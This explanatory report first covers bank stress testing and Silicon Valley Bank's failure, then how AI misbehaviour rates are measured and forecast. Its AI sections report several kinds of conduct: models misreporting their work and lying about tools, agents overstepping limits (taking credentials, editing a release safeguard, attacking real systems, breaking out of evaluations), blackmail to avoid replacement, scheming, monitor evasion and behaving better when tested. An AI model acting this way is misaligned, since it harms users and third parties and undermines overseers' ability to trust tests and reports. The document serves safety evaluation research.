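Accounting rules also kept most of the loss out of the bank's capital. A bank that intends to hold a bond to maturity, and is able to, may record it at cost instead of market value. The bank recorded 78% of its securities this way. It showed the rest at market value in its accounts, but US rules let banks of its type leave the unrealised losses on them out of regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve calculates that counting those losses would have lowered the bank's CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, which was still slightly above the average reported by similar banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* shows that the bank's capital was not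 unusually low on either measure, partly because it classified most of its securities as held to maturity.

Recording bonds at cost is reasonable as long as a bank can wait for them to mature. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which gave depositors a strong reason to leave before others did. They withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. If they had stayed, the bank could have kept the bonds and collected every payment, although it would have earned little or nothing on them as deposit rates rose.

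Silicon Valley Bank had not yet taken a Federal Reserve stress test. Its average assets passed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but a transition period delayed its first test until 2024. Under the rules in force before 2019, its first test would have been in 2020.

Taking part in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank. Fortune (2023) points out that the scenarios, published in February 2022, missed the coming rise in rates. Long-term rates fell in the severely adverse scenario, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Mises Wire, a publication critical of central banks, argues that the milder baseline scenario may have been more damaging because rates rose in it. It adds that the bank would probably have passed easily, since its Tier 1 ratio was 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for the 33 banks in the test. Nobody can verify this,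 but it is plausible for a bank with far more bonds than loans.

Even a scenario with rising rates would have shown only the lower interest income, not the fall in the value of the bonds. The test projects regulatory capital, from which the bank could exclude its unrealised bond losses. The pre-2019 rules would have counted the losses on bonds available for sale, but not those on the much larger amount held to maturity.

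Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, acknowledged in June 2023 that the stress tests had considered unusually large credit losses, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's weakness was its exposure to interest rates (Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War*). The 2023 test used a scenario set before the bank failed and again projected no damage to securities from rising rates, although the Federal Reserve noted that the largest banks had large unrealised losses (FindKnowDo's *FRB Finds Large Banks Can Absorb Big Losses*).

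A much simpler measure, unrealised losses relative to CET1, had revealed the problem. In June 2022 Federal Reserve staff listed the banks where it was highest. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list and was larger than any bank ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. That summer supervisors found the bank's method for setting credit-loss provisions only partly satisfactory, but the accompanying discussion of unrealised losses covered only larger banks. None of the staff's reviews considered a rapid withdrawal of deposits.

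The economist Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory filings were enough, without a stress test, to show that by early March 2023 it was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. The June 2022 list supports him on the bond losses. But filings cannot show when depositors will leave, and the bank operated for months with large unrealised losses before they did. The Federal Reserve suggested that supervisors use reverse stress tests on individual banks and reconsider how capital requirements reflect interest-rate risk.

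### Checking a projection when the scenario never happens

A stress projection estimates the loss in a particular scenario, and severe scenarios rarely occur. If the model projects that the illustrative book would lose $48 million in a deep recession, and the bank loses $10 million over nine ordinary quarters, the projection could still have been right, too high or too low.

Running the model with actual economic conditions, as Frame and colleagues did, solves part of the problem, but it requires the model's parameters and detailed loan data, and it tests the model only under conditions that have occurred. OFHEO's forecast errors were fairly small between 2002 and 2006 and became large only when house prices fell. A back-test in 2005 would have shown defaults slightly above the forecast, but not how large the error would become. But the forecasts were consistently too low, and re-estimating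 the model removed that bias. A persistent error in one direction is therefore worth investigating even while it is small.

This back-test covers one model and two companies, so it shows how large a model error can be but not how large such errors usually are. Comparing projected with actual losses at many banks would better show the typical error. But as with the 1-in-1,000 loss, banks tested in the same recession are not independent checks, and in the United States they also share the supervisor's models.

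Loan losses during the 2020 pandemic were far below the Federal Reserve's projections, but the projections left out the quick recovery and government support, so the gap does not show that the Fed's models were too pessimistic.

The usual defence of stress tests is that they measure a bank's capacity to absorb a loss and do not predict one. On this view the scenario need not occur, because capital that could cover a severe recession can also cover other losses. This is a good answer to the complaint that the 11% fall in house prices in OFHEO's scenario was too mild. A scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible would have required so much capital that the cost could have exceeded the benefit.

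The defence does not cover model error. By the third quarter of 2008, the best of the re-estimated models estimated the loss under OFHEO's own scenario at 3.7% of the loans, about seven times the original model's figure. If that estimate is right, the companies lacked the capacity that the test had found, even under the conditions OFHEO chose.

The defence also does not help when a loss is missing from the measure of capital itself. Judging by its CET1 ratio of 12.1%, Silicon Valley Bank could absorb heavy losses on its loans, but by the end of 2022 the fall in bond prices had already used up most of that capacity.

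## Observed rates and worst-case findings of AI misbehaviour

A bank's provision and its stress loss can differ several-fold without either being wrong, and so can two published figures on AI misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did something a user would strongly object to in 0.063% of simulated coding tasks, and that it tried to get around a restriction in 19% of runs in a test that OpenAI built to see whether it would.

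Misbehaviour here means that an AI system deceives its users or acts outside its instructions. The 0.063% is an estimated base rate, which is how often a system misbehaves across a defined population of ordinary uses. The 19% is a worst-case finding, meaning that testers produced the misbehaviour by searching for or constructing conditions likely to bring it out.

Neither percentage means much without its denominator. In studies of chatbots, the denominator is usually the number of replies. In studies of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, it is the number of runs, or attempts at a task.

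### Rates on real conversations

Before releasing a model, developers mostly test it on prompts they wrote or selected to be difficult. These tests show how the model handles difficult prompts, but they give little information about how often users will see it misbehave. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from production data (real conversations with users). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a longer study in 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

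The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that fail each check is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to replies that users actually received. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts after the release but before they looked at those replies.

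| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about one reply out of 480, three times as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast predicted this increase but not the rise in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and the researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

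A rate per reply understates how likely a user is to encounter misbehaviour over a whole conversation. If a model lies about tools in one of every 480 replies and the replies are independent, about 2% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one such lie. The true share is probably lower, since a model that has lied once may repeat the lie in the same conversation.

The study also leaves out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

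### Rates for coding agents

An agent with access to files and accounts can do more damage than a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, applies the same method to 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had earlier given to Codex. A language model imitated the responses of outside tools, so Astra could not affect live systems.

A monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at grade 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times (0.135%). Neither model received a grade 4, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

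In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a credential from a running service and used that credential to read the service's messages. In another case, it altered a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code. An organisation that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six cases of this severity daily.

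The monitor assigned grades 1 and 2, which cover lesser faults such as overstating success, to 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. The same results could therefore give Astra a misbehaviour rate of 0.06% or 14%, depending on which grades are counted.

OpenAI considers the result more informative about risk inside the company than among customers, who use the model differently. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the real one from two versions of a task, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

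### Scenarios built to provoke misbehaviour

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known study using constructed scenarios, in June 2025. The study gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the company's emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and contained compromising information about him. Over 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few options other than harm or failure, and stated that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

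Other developers have since run similar tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming, which it defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, in controlled tests of several companies' models. The Astra system card has a larger set of tests, all run without some or all of the safeguards that customers get:

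| Behaviour in a constructed test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted, off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI warns against reading such figures as rates in normal use. It deliberately chose the hardest hacking tasks and repeatedly revised the message-board test until the test brought out the behaviour.

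Test conditions can change the measured rate substantially. OpenAI repeated the office test with the instructions that customers' agents receive by default, which specify when the model should ask for approval. Sol's overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate hardly changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### The UK tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found misbehaviour that it had not set out to provoke. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI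 found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but that is not the share of runs with misbehaviour, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

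AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

It then built a simulation modelled on such incidents, without giving agents access to any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with its hacking filters off, completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

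The Astra system card reports an earlier AISI test in which the same behaviour occurred in 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%. The instructions in those runs did not mention whether the internet was off limits. AISI then reworded the task to make the prohibition more explicit, which reduced the count to 2 out of 500, or 0.4%. The gap between 12% and 29.2%, by contrast, may come from different versions of the test.

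Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. In OpenAI's test, Sol attacked off-limits systems in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Skill may explain part of Astra's higher rate there, because a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts. It probably does not explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than Sol.

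### From a test result to a frequency in use

People tend to leave out the test conditions when they repeat such results. The Help Net Security article states that the tests ran in a simulation with filters off, but its headline mentions neither and reads as if the attacks happened to real software. The words "despite being told not to" best fit the runs with rewritten instructions, in which AISI saw complete attacks only occasionally. A reader who combines the headline with the 29.2% could wrongly conclude that Astra attacks other people's software in almost a third of its uses, against explicit orders. The headline does not make this mistake itself, since it states no frequency, but nothing in it prevents a reader from making it.

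To turn the 29.2% into a frequency in use, one would have to know how often ordinary use resembles the test:

rate in use = share of uses that resemble the test × rate in the test + the contribution of all other uses

If one task in 100,000 resembled AISI's simulation, such tasks would add about three attacks per million tasks, and if one in 100 did, they would add about 2,900. Nobody knows the actual share, and it will change as people give agents harder tasks and wider access.

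Williams and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's "challenging prompts" with its record in production, as the table shows. OpenAI regularly tests its models on these prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They should be a better guide to real use than invented scenarios. The table's categories are kinds of content that OpenAI's policies disallow, so they cover more than deception.

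| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in production, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The test rate is more than 1,200 times the production rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so dividing by a fixed number would not convert test rates into production rates. The test also did not reliably show the direction of change. In 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the challenging prompts showed the correct direction in seven and the simulation did in 12.

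### When a low rate passes for proof of safety

In the bottom two rows of that table, real failures followed a test with no failures. Relying on a clean result like that is as easy a mistake as being too alarmed by a bad one.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks to Astra with greater confidence. Among other evidence, it cited what appears to be its test with planted systems, where the rates were 48% for Sol without production safeguards and 0% for Astra. On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. According to the card, the test involved two planted services and unusually difficult hacking tasks. AISI published its 29.2% later that month. The 54,218 coding tasks still support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better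 than Sol, but the 0% result alone was very weak evidence of how Astra would treat off-limits systems in a different exercise.

A low rate may also mean that the monitor missed some cases. The monitor that raised the 34 serious flags relied partly on Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. According to the same system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more cases. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could catch highly destructive actions from the actions alone, so this problem matters more for deception, where a lie and an honest mistake can look identical from outside.

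Some failures appear only after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before wider internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while it was monitoring the model's internal work. Long tasks on networked systems are hard to reproduce in a 24-hour review.

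Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. According to the system card, Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

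Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Estimating such rates requires other statistical methods.

### Incidents on real systems

Rare failures occurred outside simulations in 2026. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal hacking evaluations. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security lists all three incidents among cases that arose during developers' tests of their systems.

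These incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of cases they were drawn from. Anthropic has provided some of this information. It scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

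Four in 9.2 million is fewer than one in two million, which is far too low as a measure of how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity to break into something. All four incidents occurred in hacking exercises from a single supplier, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access while a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. The rate among those exercises must have been much higher. Claude also did the second-stage review, so the count depends on how well a model recognises misbehaviour by its own family. AISI has been reviewing its own records too, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

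### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish what it will do. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for alignment tests because a model that notices a test can refrain from misbehaving until it ends, whereas noticing a test cannot give a model a skill it lacks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

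Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations, some of which were users informally trying out the model, and to 5.1% of simulated ones. Many tests were recognisable from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

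Models think unprompted about being tested less often than they can spot a test when asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

A test understates a model's misbehaviour if the model behaves better when it recognises the test, and there is some direct evidence that models do this. In a variant of the blackmail study, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was a test. For a later model, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. The second result is stronger evidence because the researchers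 directly changed the model's awareness of being tested.

The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI points out in the system card that a model that thinks it is in a game may be careless in ways it would not be with real systems. In AISI's simulation, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was fake, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had concluded that the environment was fake, the 29.2% would overstate how often it would attack on a real network. AISI was running further experiments to find out when the card appeared.

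This problem also affects base rates, though less. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness probably does not explain Astra's better result. This check cannot rule out awareness that the model did not write down. Transformer, a publication on AI, argues that Astra's true rate may be higher than the measured one because the model puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors.

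A model that believes it is in a simulation can still attack real systems if that belief is false. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation, but the systems it entered were real. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. Even if AISI's experiments show that Astra attacks only systems it believes are fake, the risk to real systems will depend on how often that belief is wrong.

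## Forecasting rare AI misbehaviour from small tests

A developer whose tests show no misbehaviour still has to estimate how often the model will misbehave over millions of uses. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 tests that resemble ordinary use and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but a rate near that limit would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

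The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a developer would need about three million clean tests to rule out a rate of 1 in a million. Even this assumes the tests are independent and the tester notices every failure. To forecast from fewer tests, a developer has to learn more from each test than whether it passed.

### How close each query comes to failure

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability shows how near the query came to failure, which a single answer can't show.

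The direct way to measure a query's failure rate is to ask it many times and count the failures. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead used the probability that the model gives one particular sentence, or one keyword in that sentence. This takes less computation because they could calculate it without generating any answers.

Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one, so most of the risk often comes from those few. To forecast a deployment of 100,000 queries, a developer needs to know the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 exceeds. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain such a query only by luck.

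Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a large sample. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, and they apply it to a score calculated from each elicitation probability p:

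score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. In the Gumbel case, the share of queries above a given score falls by a constant factor for each equal step up in the score, once the score is high enough. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. The theorem does not prove that the Gumbel family applies, or show how far into the tail a sample must reach before the line is straight. The researchers support the assumption by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, and by checking the forecasts.

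### A small extrapolation

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10^−4), and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1% (10^−3). If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by the same ratio, here three quarters, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.69, or 2.1%.

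Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line:

| Forecast | Meaning | Result for 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries | About 2.1% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries above a chosen threshold, here 1% | About one in 26,000, or four queries |
| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one answer is a failure, with one answer per query | About 42%, counting only the riskiest 1% of queries |

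The aggregate risk corresponds to an average of about half a failure in 100,000 uses. If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, there would almost certainly have been no failures, and the simple upper bound would have been 300 failures in 100,000 uses. The extrapolated figure is much lower, but it holds only if the line stays straight beyond the test data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

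In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical or biological topics, aiming to get dangerous information out of four Claude models. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown.

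The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast of the tail depends mainly on ordinary queries. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, where an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Experiment | Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
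| Dangerous information | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large, although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This matters because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance.

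The worst-query errors for misaligned actions are tiny, probably in part because a forecast cannot miss by a large factor when the true probability is close to 1. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

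All the deployments were small compared with real ones. The researchers could not generate millions or billions of queries to check their forecasts, but they argue that forecasting for billions needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That understates the difficulty, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, and they tested at most about three. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

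### Measuring each query's risk cheaply

The forecasts also depend on how well the probability of one fixed sentence stands in for the probability of all the harmful answers a model could give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer, as judged by another model.

The researchers first showed that testing one answer per request can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

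Sampling every query 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it refuse less often and sample answers from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 50 harmful ones. Each is weighted by 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

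The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original, or it will mostly give answers that the original almost never would, which makes the estimate noisy. The researchers therefore tune the size of the change on a tenth of the queries. On tests of harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the rarest failures, even 10,000 samples are an unreliable benchmark, because they may contain only one failure or none.

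The method made it practical to test how much wording matters. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, 7,725 in all, without trying to trick the target models. Many paraphrases changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one request had a risk of about one in a million, while its riskiest paraphrase had a risk of 19%.

Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to a test set and treated the other 70% as deployment. They estimated the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a risk threshold as:

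1 − (share of test queries at or below the threshold)^n

If 1% of the test queries exceed the threshold, for example, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers plot these forecasts against the results for the deployment set and call the approximation reliable, but they do not give an average error to compare with those of Jones and colleagues.

This was an easier task than forecasting real deployment. The deployment set was only slightly more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split of paraphrases would put different wordings of the same request in both. The formula also does not extrapolate. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, its forecast is a zero chance for any number of new queries, even though the simple bound would allow about one in 770 to exceed it. Angell and colleagues suggest that others could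 use their risk estimates in the line-fitting method, which would address this.

Their method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have this access, but outside testers of commercial models usually do not.

### Tests of the method on other queries

Before these two studies, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often artificial prompts would lead a model to choose one particular token (a word or part of a word). Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied a different sampling technique to rare outputs, but mainly studied the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

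Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested line fitting most directly, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

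Jones and colleagues had found that overestimates were more common than underestimates. One likely reason for the difference is that they generated all their queries for a topic from the same instructions, which made the queries fairly uniform, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast works only if the tail stays straight up to the deployment size and the test set includes the riskiest kinds of queries. The second condition fails when a dangerous kind of query is common enough to occur in deployment but too rare to appear in the test.

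They also prove that even a very close match between test queries and real ones does not guarantee similar tails. Suppose two in every million real queries are of a much riskier kind that the test distribution lacks. The two distributions are almost identical by common statistical measures, yet a deployment of a million queries has an 86% chance of including at least one of the risky ones. If a model's behaviour on common queries is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a forecaster who has only the common ones cannot do well.

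Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the error in forecasting the second from the first, and train the model to reduce it. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. They tried this only on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

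In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model behaves in rare, extreme ways, using only its answers and not its weights. They generate prompts from random numbers with the help of a small language model, keep the tenth that produces the most extreme behaviour, generate prompts similar to those, and repeat. Three rounds reach behaviour so extreme that only about one prompt in 1,000 would produce it. With 3,700 queries, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write an answer of at least 20,000 tokens for about one prompt in 3,000.

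The study is about overlong answers, which waste money but are not deception. It is still useful because the estimate for the same target changed by up to two orders of magnitude when the researchers generated the prompts with a different small model. They state that their figures allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### When use departs from the tested queries

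These methods attach a probability to a rare bad outcome, as the 99.9% threshold does for bank losses. The probability applies when the tested model answers queries drawn at random from the distribution that the tester sampled.

The first condition fails when users adapt. In the small extrapolation above, 100,000 uses produced about half a failure on average. If someone finds a query with a 2.1% elicitation probability and shares it, and it accounts for 1,000 of the next 100,000 uses, the average rises to about 21 failures with the same model. The paraphrase results suggest that finding such a query would not take much skill, since ordinary rewording can raise the risk enormously.

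Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the distribution of queries and that adversaries may adapt. They hope that for many risks past queries are representative of future ones, so that developers can build test sets from earlier use or a small trial release. They also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among live queries and updating the forecast as evidence comes in. This should work for gradual changes but gives less protection against a trick that spreads within hours, particularly if measuring each live query requires many samples.

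A new model breaks the second condition, because its elicitation probabilities may differ for every query. Developers can rerun the old queries on the new model, but they cannot assume the old forecast still holds. Williams and colleagues compared their simulated deployment with assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. These failures were common enough to count after the release, but developers would have to wait much longer to check a forecast of a one-in-a-million failure.

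Long tasks pose a different problem, because the model's own actions affect what it faces next. An agent that has found a stolen password at step 20 is in a situation that a test set of single queries would rarely include.

Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with models that do not reason at length before answering. They propose extending importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user's replies and multiplying the corrections for each turn. In long tasks, these products could vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. If the correction were one half at each of 20 turns, for example, a failure would count as only about a millionth of a failure, while runs with larger corrections would count for far more. The result would also depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves.

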